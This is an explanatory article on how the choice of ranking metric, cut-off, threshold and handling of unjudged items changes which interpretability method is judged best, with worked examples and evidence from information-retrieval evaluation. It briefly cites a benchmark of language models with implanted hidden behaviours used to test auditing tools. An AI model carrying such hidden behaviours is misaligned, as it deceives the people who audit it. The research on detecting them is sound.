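# How the choice of ranking metric changes verdicts about interpretability methods

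## What interpretability methods rank, and how a winner is chosen

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. A network is a very large set of learned numbers, and reading them one by one explains little, so researchers have built methods that pick out the parts that mattered. Many of these methods return a list of items ranked by attribution, a score for how much each item contributed to the model's output, with the highest scores first.

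Different methods applied to the same model often return different lists. To decide which method to trust, researchers use a ranking metric, a rule that turns each method's list into a number. The verdict is what they conclude from the numbers, such as that one method is best or that five methods come in a certain order. A different metric can produce a different verdict from the same lists.

### What is on the lists

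The most popular methods rank the features of a single input, such as the words in a sentence or the pixels in a picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as a function f that maps an input x with d features to a number f(x). The method then returns d numbers, which split the credit or blame for f(x) among the features. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran four common methods on one sentence from a film review, which the language model BERT had classified as positive or negative. One method ranked the word "eastwood" at the top, another in the middle, and two at the bottom. A developer who suspected that the model classified reviews by the names in them could not have confirmed or ruled this out from the four rankings.

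*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) notes that an explanation can also point to the training data. Suppose a classifier labels a friendly review as hostile. The developer may want a ranked list of the training examples that pushed the model toward that label, and the top one could be a similar review that was mislabeled.

Other methods rank the connections inside a model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, gives the model unfinished sentences. One says that Mary and John have gone to a shop and ends with "John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A method scores each connection between the model's components by how much it contributes to that answer. The top-ranked connections make up a circuit, a subset of the model that supposedly carries out the behaviour. Testing every connection separately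 takes too long in a large model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers therefore often rank the connections with a faster approximation first and then confirm the top ones by direct intervention.

The last kind of item is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, though Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) doubt that it does in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher can rank the directions by how well each one separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then build a detector from the top few.

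Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one detector of harmful requests from a single SAE direction and another from about twenty. Both did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity. This result and similar ones from other groups led the team to pause basic SAE research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) later described the team's wider shift toward work that researchers can test on concrete tasks with current models.

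So verdicts help settle which tools people use to debug and audit models, and which lines of research continue. But a good score does not guarantee a useful tool. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, and some tools that scored well there when tested on their own did not make an AI agent any better at uncovering the behaviours.

### Why ground truth is scarce

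Scoring a list would be simple with ground truth, the correct answer about which items the model relied on, but almost nobody has it for an ordinary trained network. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which the method was supposed to supply. They reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and found no agreed standard.

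A model may not use the same evidence as a person, so human judgments of the right answer can mislead when used to rank interpretability methods. Bastings and colleagues collect examples from earlier work. One image classifier recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs, and BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignored the prose when the reviewer had included a rating such as "3 out of 10". A person asked to mark the important words in such a review would probably underline "tedious" and "wooden", so a method that correctly put "3" first would score worse.

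*AttributionLab* (2023) points out that an attribution can look reasonable even when the network uses other features, and that a correct attribution can look unreasonable. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that when a heat map highlights an odd part of an image, the viewer cannot tell whether the method or the model has failed.

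The problem may be more basic for SAEs. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether a language model contains a set of "true concepts" at all. If it does not, there is no ground truth to find.

Researchers use substitutes for the true ranking. Some use labels for the items that should matter, taken either from human annotators or from the logic of the task. Some build the data or the model so that they know what the model relies on. Others remove the highly ranked items and measure how much the model's output changes.

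That removal is called ablation, a term that covers removing or replacing part of an input or a model to see how the output changes. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qiao and co-workers deleted single words from a document and compared the scores that a search engine built on BERT gave it before and after. Only a few words in each document made much difference, and these were often words that also appeared in the search query. A word can simply be deleted, but a pixel or a component inside a network has to be replaced with something. This replacement value might be zero, an average, or the value that the same part takes on another input.

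A proxy metric is a score used in place of a comparison with ground truth. Bastings and colleagues list several that researchers had tried by 2021, including human reasoning, gradients, changes in the predicted probability and simpler models trained to imitate the original. These proxies led to "divergent recommendations" about which method to use. Bastings and colleagues instead create the ground truth by inserting made-up words into real texts and having those words determine the label.

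### From lists to a verdict

Researchers pick a winner in much the same way whichever substitute they choose. Each method produces a list for every test input, and the metric is used to score each list. The researchers then average each method's scores over all the inputs and rank the methods by their averages.

An invented example shows how little it can take to change the result. Suppose experimenters plant one decisive word in each of three reviews and score a method by the rank it gives that word, where 1 is perfect.

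| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Method B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Method B wins by the mean and method A wins by the median, even though both averages use the same lists and scores. Either average is reasonable. Someone who can check only the top word would want A, while someone who must avoid a bad miss would want B.

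Researchers make several choices before they average, starting with the settings of the methods themselves. Bastings and colleagues tested six variants of a plain gradient method and eight of a related method called integrated gradients. The variants differed in details such as whether the calculation started from the model's raw score or its probability. These details had a large effect, and some settings that earlier papers had dismissed beat the ones those papers recommended.

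Whoever designs a ranking must also decide whether a method should get credit for finding connections that push the model away from the right answer. Mueller and colleagues think both answers are defensible, so they use two metrics. One rewards finding the parts that help the model do the task, and the other rewards finding any part with a strong effect, including harmful ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that drew eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. It keeps the two metrics separate and marks a best and a second-best method for each.

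A circuit also needs a cut-off, which sets how far down the ranked list it extends. To reduce the reliance on a researcher's choice of cut-off, Mueller and colleagues score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combine the results. This seems a clear improvement on a single cut-off, though someone still has to choose the sizes.

The ranking also depends on the models and inputs tested. One method in the same benchmark measures the exact effect of replacing each connection, while its rivals approximate it. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model, this method came first with a score of 0.02, where 0 is best, and four rivals scored 0.03. On Qwen-2.5, another small model, it scored 0.49, and the best rival scored 0.01. A researcher who tested only GPT-2 would therefore have named a different winner than one who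 tested only Qwen-2.5. Only a statistical test can show whether the difference between 0.02 and 0.03 is real.

Such choices probably explain much of the confusion in the literature. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) traces conflicting findings about attribution methods to studies that use different replacement values, datasets and thresholds. Fixing those settings makes studies comparable, but the fixed settings may still be wrong, and researchers still have to choose a metric. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the LATEC benchmark, in which Klein and co-workers ran 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations and found that conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven earlier surveys, lists as a recurring problem that authors rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements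 between metrics.

A method that clearly outranks its competitors may still be a poor one. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that, without ground truth, most metrics give only a rough idea of how a method compares with its competitors.

### Measuring agreement between two orderings

Researchers mostly use Kendall's tau or the Spearman correlation to measure how far two metrics disagree. Both coefficients measure the agreement between two orderings of the same items.

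Kendall's tau works on pairs. Take every possible pair of items and check whether the two orderings place it the same way round. Then

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 when the orderings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose one metric orders four methods A, B, C, D and another orders them B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one, A and B, flips, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

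The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of raw scores, and it also ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. In the example, A and B each move one place, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Because the formula squares the differences, one item that moves a long way lowers the correlation more than several items that each move a little.

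Tau and the Spearman correlation both describe the whole ordering, but a verdict often concerns only the top. If C and D had changed places instead of A and B, both numbers would have been the same, but the winner would not have changed. Among ten methods, swapping the top two leaves tau at 0.96, so two metrics can agree almost perfectly and still rank different methods first.

The same measures apply to the lists themselves. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and co-workers of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since each method defines importance in its own way. This is partly right, but most methods are also meant to identify the features that mattered most to the prediction,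 as Bastings and colleagues reply in effect. Experimenters can check whether a method does this when they have planted the important features themselves.

### The same problem in search engines

Information retrieval, the study of search engines, has compared ranked lists for much longer than interpretability research has. Clough and Sanderson, in *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections*, trace the standard approach to experiments at the Cranfield library in Britain between 1958 and 1966. TREC, a yearly American evaluation campaign, made it popular from 1992 on. Voorhees, in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, explains that the approach is appealing because experiments on a fixed collection cost less than studies with users and give researchers more control.

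Such a test collection consists of documents, queries, and judgments of whether a document is relevant to a query, according to the textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009). The judgments are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can read a whole collection for every query. At TREC, assessors read only the documents that the competing systems ranked highly, and researchers often count the unjudged documents as irrelevant.

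The vocabulary carries over to interpretability almost term by term.

| Information retrieval | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Query | The input whose output needs explaining (for a circuit, a whole task) |
| Document | Item: an input feature, training example, connection or SAE direction |
| Relevance judgment | Judgment: a label saying whether an item is truly relevant |
| System | Interpretability method |

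The comparison with document retrieval is weakest for human judgments. Clough and Sanderson describe experiments in which assessors disagreed markedly about which documents were relevant, but the order of the systems hardly changed. Errors in human labels for explanations may well affect rankings more. A person who reads a document is a reasonable authority on whether it answers a query, but no such authority exists on what a network relied on, and a hundred people might all overlook the watermark. Averaging their labels would not correct that shared error, although it can cancel out disagreements between them.

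Retrieval metrics also usually treat each document's relevance as independent of the others. But the parts of a network interact, so removing ten connections at once may have a very different effect from the sum of removing each one separately. Mueller and colleagues give this as one possible reason their exact method, which tests connections one at a time, did not always come first. They also ran it on fewer examples than the other methods because it was so slow, which may be the simpler explanation.

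## How different formulas score the same list

Even if experimenters know which items on a list influenced the model, because they planted those items, they still need a formula to turn the list into a score.

Suppose two methods rank the same ten items, three of which truly mattered. Method A puts those three at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and method B puts them at ranks 3, 4 and 5. Someone reading down A's list finds one of the three immediately and the other two only at the end, while someone reading B's list passes two irrelevant items and then finds all three in a row.

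### Seven formulas

The simplest formula is precision at k, the share of the top k items that are true. With k = 5, A scores 1/5, or 0.2, and B scores 3/5, or 0.6. Neither the order within the top five nor anything below it affects the score. Precision at k therefore suits someone who will check a fixed number of items, such as a developer with time to inspect five training examples. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, point out that it is also easy to interpret, since a precision at 10 of 0.4 can only mean that four of the top ten documents are relevant. They add that it averages poorly across queries, because ten documents may cover most of the relevant ones for one query and very few for another.

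Recall at k counts the same items but divides by the number of true items, so at k = 5 A scores 1/3 and B scores 1. It suits someone who wants to know how much of the full answer the top k contains. When k equals the number of true items, precision and recall are equal. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, set k this way to score methods that trace a language model's answers to its training documents. If the model learned a fact from 50 documents, the score is the share of those 50 that a method ranks in its top 50.

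Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, argue that recall is a poor measure of satisfaction because a real user cannot know what the system missed. A developer debugging an unfamiliar model cannot know this either. But an experimenter who planted the true items does know, and can use recall to find out which method would miss more of them.

Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first true item, which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.33. The remaining true items don't affect the score, so the metric suits someone who needs a single good lead. Because the only possible scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, strong systems often tie, according to *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (2023).

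Average precision takes in every true item. At each one, the researcher computes the precision of the list down to that point, then averages the results:

average precision = (1/p₁ + 2/p₂ + … + m/pₘ) / m,

where m is the number of true items and p₁ to pₘ are their ranks from the top down. A scores (1/1 + 2/9 + 3/10)/3, or 0.51, and B scores (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3, or 0.48. A's single hit at rank 1 supplies about two thirds of its score. Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023), in *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, cite an interpretation by Robertson, in which average precision is the precision to expect across a population of users who want different numbers of relevant items. So it suits a researcher who does not know how far readers will go, though they will all start at the top.

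Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives each true item a credit of 1/log₂(rank + 1), then divides the total by the total for a perfect list. The credit is 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10, so the top of the list again counts most. A's credits add up to 1.59 and B's to 1.32, and a perfect list's add up to 2.13, so A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.62. Researchers can also weight the credits, which makes nDCG useful when some true items matter more than others and should appear first.

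The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the fraction of true-false item pairs in which the true item ranks higher, with a tie counting as half. The example has three true items and seven false ones, which makes 21 pairs. A's first true item outranks all seven false ones and its other two outrank none, so A scores 7/21, or 0.33. Each of B's true items outranks five false ones, so B scores 15/21, or 0.71. A random order would score 0.5 on average, so A is worse than chance by this measure. AUROC gives every part of the list equal weight, so it suits someone who wants true items separated from false ones throughout the list.

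The last formula is the depth of the last true item, pₘ, which is 10 for A and 5 for B. Lower is better. Diaz and colleagues trace it to a measure by Cooper and recommend this kind of score for users who need every relevant item, as in a patent search. When a method returns only the top of a list, they place the missing true items at the bottom of the full list, because placing them just after the cut would reward a method for returning almost nothing.

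| Metric | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.33 | A |
| Average precision | 0.51 | 0.48 | A |
| nDCG | 0.75 | 0.62 | A |
| Precision at 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |
| AUROC | 0.33 | 0.71 | B |
| Depth of last true item | 10 | 5 | B |

These metrics split three to three on which method is better. Adding recall at 5 would give B a majority, but on a single list recall at 5 always puts methods in the same order as precision at 5, so it would add no new information.

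Interpretability researchers use close variants of most of these formulas. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that scores attributions on time series with planted ground truth, includes AUROC, a check of the top K points, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates. It also includes the "pointing game", which tests only whether the highest-scored point is a true one, so A would pass and B would fail.

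### When true items are rare

AUROC and average precision both depend on how many false items sit above each true one. The i-th true item, at rank pᵢ, has pᵢ − i false items above it. In a list of n items,

AUROC = 1 − the average of (pᵢ − i)/(n − m),

average precision = 1 − the average of (pᵢ − i)/pᵢ.

AUROC and average precision differ only in the divisor. AUROC divides by the total number of false items, which is the same for every true item. Average precision divides by the true item's own rank, so false items near the top lower the score more.

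*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for classifiers. When a true item is directly below a false one, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises average precision more near the top. In the example, moving B's first true item from rank 3 to rank 2 adds 0.05 to its AUROC and 0.06 to its average precision. Moving A's second true item from rank 9 to rank 8 also adds 0.05 to AUROC, but only 0.01 to average precision.

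In a long list with few true items, the two divisors can differ greatly. Suppose a method ranks 10,000 training examples, ten of which mattered, and puts those ten at ranks 91 to 100. Each true item ranks below only 90 of the 9,990 false ones, so AUROC is about 0.99. But average precision is about 0.06 and precision at 10 is zero, because a developer reading from the top would go through 90 examples before finding one that mattered.

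The AUROC is high because the method correctly left 9,900 false items below rank 100. If the experimenters kept only the top 200 items, AUROC would fall to 0.53, but average precision would not change. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, gives a similar example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

Two metrics can agree on which method is better even if one of them gives flattering scores. A second method that put the ten true examples at ranks 41 to 50 would beat the first on both metrics, though by only about 0.005 on AUROC. The metrics give different verdicts when a method does much better at one end of the list and worse at the other. A third method might put nine true examples at ranks 1 to 9 and the tenth at rank 10,000. Its average precision would be 0.90, against the first method's 0.06, but its AUROC would also be 0.90, below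 the first method's 0.99.

*Resolving power* (2023) gives the general condition, which goes back to work by Davis and Goadrich, for when AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve rank two methods in the same order. Each method's ROC curve plots the share of true items found against the share of false items met as a reader moves down its list. The two metrics agree if one method's ROC curve is never below the other's, but they may disagree if the curves cross.

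McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between average precision and AUROC should depend on how the ranking will be used. Average precision suits cases where false leads are expensive, such as choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missing a true item is the greater danger, or when nobody has specified a use, since there is then no reason to value one correction above another. They reject the common belief that average precision is the better metric whenever true items are rare, a claim they found in 424 publications, 167 of which made it without a citation.

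The argument against the blanket rule seems right, but their default fits interpretability less well. People read attributions from the top and won't look at the last 9,000 training examples, so even a benchmark without a specific user usually has some reason to favour the top of the list. However, average precision summarises the precision-recall curve, and *Resolving power* notes that estimates of this curve are imprecise when samples are small and true items are very rare.

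AUROC can also mislead someone who must not miss anything. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) examines a filter meant to shorten a language model's input by dropping candidates with low word-matching scores. The filter had to keep all but a few of the useful candidates, so its cut-off was the third-lowest score among them. The matching score had an AUROC of 0.56 on the data used to set the cut-off and 0.82 on the data used to check it, although the second figure was based on only nine useful candidates. The filter rejected just 96 of 1,192 candidates. AUROC averages over all pairs, so it doesn't show where the lowest few true items lie. A depth measure would have been more informative here.

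### Cut-offs and thresholds

Changing k can change which method scores higher, even when the formula stays the same. In the ten-item example, A has the higher precision at k = 1 and k = 2. The methods tie at k = 3, and B leads from k = 4 to k = 9.

Metrics designed for whole lists have the same problem if researchers apply them only to the top of the list. Over all ten items, A scores higher than B on both average precision and nDCG. Over only the top five, A's average precision falls from 0.51 to 0.33 and its nDCG from 0.75 to 0.47. B's average precision stays at 0.48 and its nDCG at 0.62, so B scores higher on both.

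The phrase "average precision at k" is ambiguous too. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, find several versions in use. One divides by the number of known relevant items, and another divides by that number or k, whichever is smaller. With 100 relevant items and k = 10, a perfect top ten scores 0.1 under the first version and 1 under the second. The choice can reorder methods only when scores are averaged over several lists, because it rescales all methods' scores on any one list equally but changes how much each list contributes to the average.

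An image attribution method gives every pixel a score. To evaluate the method, researchers often keep the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold and compare the resulting region with a reference region. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested how much this threshold matters. Aksoy trained an image classifier to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions, then ran seven attribution methods on 500 images and rescaled each map of scores to run from 0 to 1. Aksoy compared each thresholded region with the outlined lesion using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

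As an alternative to a single threshold, Aksoy computed IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve (AUC-IoU). The table gives each score with the method's rank in brackets. IG stands for integrated gradients, which Aksoy tested in four variants.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 (1) | 0.233 (1) | 0.148 (2) | 0.184 (1) |
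| LIME | 0.157 (4) | 0.157 (2) | 0.157 (1) | 0.141 (2) |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 (2) | 0.110 (4) | 0.054 (4) | 0.117 (3) |
| GradCAM | 0.186 (3) | 0.127 (3) | 0.067 (3) | 0.115 (4) |
| Blur IG | 0.143 (6) | 0.079 (6) | 0.047 (5) | 0.098 (5) |
| Guided IG | 0.151 (5) | 0.079 (5) | 0.041 (6) | 0.097 (6) |
| Vanilla IG | 0.090 (7) | 0.042 (7) | 0.020 (7) | 0.061 (7) |

LIME moves from fourth place to first as the threshold rises because the other methods' scores fall while its own stays the same. Kendall's tau between the rankings at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 is only 0.52.

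Aksoy also writes that the threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but that figure does not measure rankings. It compares a method's AUC-IoU with the same method's IoU at one threshold:

relative difference = (AUC-IoU − IoU)/IoU.

For vanilla IG, this figure is −33% at a threshold of 0.3 and +203% at 0.7, a swing of about 236 points, yet vanilla IG ranks last in every column. The changes in rank in the table are much better evidence that the threshold matters.

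The same percentages also have a smaller problem. The thresholds span 0.9, and Aksoy does not divide the area by that width, so a method with a constant IoU gets an AUC-IoU 10% below that IoU. This is why LIME's difference is −10% at all three thresholds. The missing division scales every AUC-IoU by the same factor, so it does not change the methods' order or XRAI's 31% lead over LIME.

With AUC-IoU, researchers don't have to pick one threshold, but it weights all 19 equally, which may not suit someone who looks only at the brightest spots. It also depends on the size of the scores. If a method squared all its scores, the order of the pixels would stay the same, but a pixel at 0.5 would drop to 0.25 and fall below a threshold of 0.3. Keeping the top 10% of pixels from each map would avoid this, since only ranks would matter. The lesion outline is a human judgment, so even the best IoU does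 not establish that a method is faithful.

The average also hides differences between images. Blur IG ranked second on small lesions and sixth on large ones, although its AUC-IoU was about 0.096 on both.

A method that ranks items perfectly still needs a threshold when someone uses it. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution on molecules, points out that an AUROC of 1 guarantees that some threshold separates the true items from the false ones. A user without ground truth cannot know what that threshold is.

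Tied scores require another arbitrary choice, which is how to order the tied items. LIME, for example, gives every pixel in a patch of an image the same score. Lu and colleagues ranked the systems from 18 retrieval tasks under two tie-breaking rules, with the same metric for both. Tau between the two rankings was above 0.95 for 14 of the tasks but only 0.74 for one.

### How often retrieval metrics agree

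The examples with A and B show that metrics can disagree, and retrieval research gives some evidence of how often. Buckley and Voorhees ranked between 73 and 124 sets of search results from each of three TREC collections, once by mean average precision and once by precision at 10. They used the most complete relevance judgments available from TREC. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.81, 0.73 and 0.72 for the three collections. At 0.72, about 14% of pairs switch order, or roughly 370 of the 2,628 pairs in that collection.

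Buckley and Voorhees treat orders with a tau above 0.9 as equivalent and see noticeable differences below 0.8. Average precision agreed better with R-precision, the name in retrieval for precision at the number of relevant documents, with tau between 0.85 and 0.92. (Bpref, the metric that they introduce in the same paper, is meant for collections where many documents are unjudged.)

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. On the collection with the lowest tau, a difference in precision at 10 had to reach 9.6% of the best score before the researchers could be 95% confident in it, compared with 7.7% for average precision. Many of the pairs that changed places may have differed by less than these thresholds on both metrics.

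In *Features of Disagreement Between Retrieval Effectiveness Measures*, Jones, Thomas and colleagues (2015) generated every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant documents in lists of up to ten. They then compared how different metrics scored about 32 million pairs of these lists.

| Pair of metrics | Share of list pairs on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| Precision at k and reciprocal rank | 40.5% |
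| Average precision and reciprocal rank | 30.1% |
| Average precision and precision at k | 20.6% |
| Average precision and nDCG | 1.3% |

These figures overstate outright reversals, because Jones and colleagues also count cases where only one of the two metrics gives a tie. Real systems also do not produce all patterns equally often, although every pattern of length ten occurred in the TREC results they checked. The low figure for average precision and nDCG supports treating them as near-substitutes on short lists, and when they disagree, it is fairly predictable which list each will score higher. Jones and colleagues compared average precision with DCG, which is nDCG before division by a perfect score. In 72% of the disagreements, DCG was higher for the list whose first relevant document came earlier, while average precision was higher for that list in only 4%.

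Two metrics can agree on every pair of individual lists but disagree when scores are averaged across inputs. Suppose each input has one true item. Reciprocal rank and depth then always agree on which of two lists is better. But if one method ranks the true item 1st on one input and 10th on another, and a second method ranks it 4th on both, the first method has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.55 to 0.25), while the second has the better mean depth (4 to 5.5, where lower is better). The averages disagree because falling from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers reciprocal rank by 0.5, while falling from rank 9 to rank 10 lowers it by only about 0.01.

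Some retrieval researchers consider such uneven steps a serious flaw. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, describes a series of papers arguing that the field should discard reciprocal rank, average precision and nDCG, or adapt them so that their values are evenly spaced. Moffat finds this a bleak view of decades of practical experiments. Evenly spaced values would not settle which method is better in the example above, because that would still depend on the use.

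### When metrics ought to disagree

Metrics that serve different purposes should sometimes disagree. Lu and colleagues take this view of metrics that emphasise different parts of a list. They see a reversal as a warning sign only when one metric is supposed to stand in for another, as when researchers score the top ten to save effort but draw conclusions about the whole list. Gupta, Kutlu and colleagues (2019) compared 23 metrics on eight TREC collections in *Correlation, Prediction and Ranking of Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*. They similarly argue that even highly correlated metrics are not interchangeable, because they can correspond to different needs.

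On this view, whether A or B is the better method depends on what the list is for. A developer who will act on the first lead should choose A, and one who will check five items should choose B. A paper that calls a method "best" therefore needs to name the use and explain why its metric and cut-off suit it.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) benchmarks methods that rank possible causes of an AI agent's behaviour. It measures how well they find the main cause by checking whether the top item is correct and computing reciprocal rank. It measures how well they recover the whole chain of causes using recall at k and average precision. Because these are separate tasks, a method could outperform another on one and do worse on the other without contradiction.

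Sarpong and Commey ask authors to use several metrics, treat none as authoritative and report where the metrics disagree. This guards against a result that holds on only one metric, though a reader with a particular use in mind still has to know which metric suits it. Authors should also say which version of "at k" they used and how they broke ties, since either choice can move a method up or down the ranking.

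With seven formulas and a free choice of k, authors who see the scores before choosing a use and a metric can often find a use for which their own method wins. Naming both before running the comparison would prevent this.

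## What happens when most items are unjudged

To score the ten-item lists, the experimenters had to know which three items were true. In a large collection, only a small fraction of the items have labels, so whoever computes the score must decide how to count the rest. That decision can change which method scores best as easily as the choice of metric can.

### How pooling works

TREC's organisers use pooling to choose which documents to label. Research groups run their systems on the same queries and submit the ranked lists, often 1,000 documents long. For each query, the organisers merge the top of each list, typically the first 100 documents, into one pool without duplicates. Assessors read every document in the pool and mark it relevant or irrelevant. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, although no assessor has read them.

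The average TREC collection that Buckley and Voorhees describe had 50 queries and about 800,000 documents, with 1,000 to 2,000 documents in each query's pool. The assessors therefore read at most about 0.25% of the collection for any one query.

Judging only the pooled documents is enough if the contributing systems together rank most of the relevant documents near the top. *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) examined the TREC results and found that the relative performance of systems looked reliable, but that measured recall was too high because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. Suppose a query has 100 relevant documents and the pool contains 60 of them. If a system retrieves 45 of those 60, plus 5 relevant documents that nobody judged, its measured recall is 45/60, or 0.75, but its real recall is 50/100, or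 0.5.

The order of the systems can stay the same despite such errors if the missing documents lower every system's score by about the same amount. To check this, researchers delete the relevant documents that only one system or group contributed, then rescore that system or group as if it had never taken part. On several TREC collections from the 1990s, this changed scores by roughly 0.5% to 2% on average, no more than scores vary when different assessors judge the documents.

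### Pools that favour their contributors

The same check gave a much worse result on AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news articles that TREC used in 2005. Fifty systems each contributed their top 55 documents per query. One of them built its queries from terms that were common in relevant documents from an older collection, instead of relying on the words of the request. It added 2,750 documents to the pool, and 405 of these were relevant documents that no other system had contributed. If it had not contributed to the pool, the same ranked lists would have given it a mean average precision of 0.20 instead of 0.27.

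Most of the other systems ranked documents highly if they contained the words of the request. A larger collection has more such documents, and this one had enough to push other relevant documents out of the top 55. The contributing systems were varied, and some involved human searchers, so variety alone did not prevent the bias. The check exposed it only because the contributors included one unusual system. If every contributor has the same bias, removing one of them changes little and the collection looks sound.

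Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) say in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* that pooling is inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool. They used the existing judgments to build a new, less biased set automatically. The new set gave more accurate evaluations than bpref, a metric designed for missing judgments, especially when the human judgments were numerous but heavily biased against some systems. NIST, the American agency that runs TREC, considers bias much worse than incompleteness and always prefers a small, fair set of judgments to a larger, possibly biased one.

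Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant mostly puts new systems at a disadvantage against the systems whose results were used to choose documents for judging. A new system that scores higher anyway is probably better, but one that scores lower may have found relevant documents that nobody judged.

### One missing label

A single missing label can reverse the verdict in the ten-item example. On average precision, method A, which ranks the three true items 1st, 9th and 10th, narrowly beats method B, which ranks them 3rd, 4th and 5th.

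Suppose nobody has judged t1, and the experimenters count it as false. A loses its only early hit, and B wins 0.33 to 0.16. If t3 is the unjudged item instead, A's lead grows, with a score of 0.61 against B's 0.42, because ranking t3 last no longer lowers A's score.

Buckley and Voorhees designed bpref, short for binary preference, so that unjudged items would not affect the score. It depends only on how many judged false items rank above each judged true one:

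bpref = 1 − the average of fᵢ/m,

where m is the number of items judged true and fᵢ is the number of judged false items above the i-th true one. Only the first m judged false items on the list count. If m is 1 or 2, the score rests on very few comparisons, so Buckley and Voorhees also define a version that counts the first m + 10:

bpref-10 = 1 − the average of gᵢ/(m + 10),

where gᵢ is the number of those false items above the i-th true one.

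The ten-item lists show why the extra ten help. Plain bpref gives both methods 0.33 with full labels and 0 when t1 is unjudged, but 0.5 for A and 0 for B when t3 is unjudged. Bpref-10 is much steadier:

| Unjudged item | Average precision, A | Average precision, B | Bpref-10, A | Bpref-10, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| t1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| t2 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
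| t3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

B has the higher bpref-10 in every row, but this doesn't make B the better method. Because the list has only seven false items, bpref-10 counts all of them. That makes it a rescaled AUROC, and AUROC favoured B from the start.

### Thinning the judgments

Buckley and Voorhees tested how missing labels affect metrics on real data by removing judgments from their three TREC collections. For each query, they shuffled the relevant documents and the judged irrelevant ones separately. They then kept the first 90% of each list, then 80%, and so on in 16 steps down to 1%, but always kept at least one relevant and ten irrelevant documents. At each step, they ranked all the systems again and computed Kendall's tau against the ranking that the same metric gave with full judgments.

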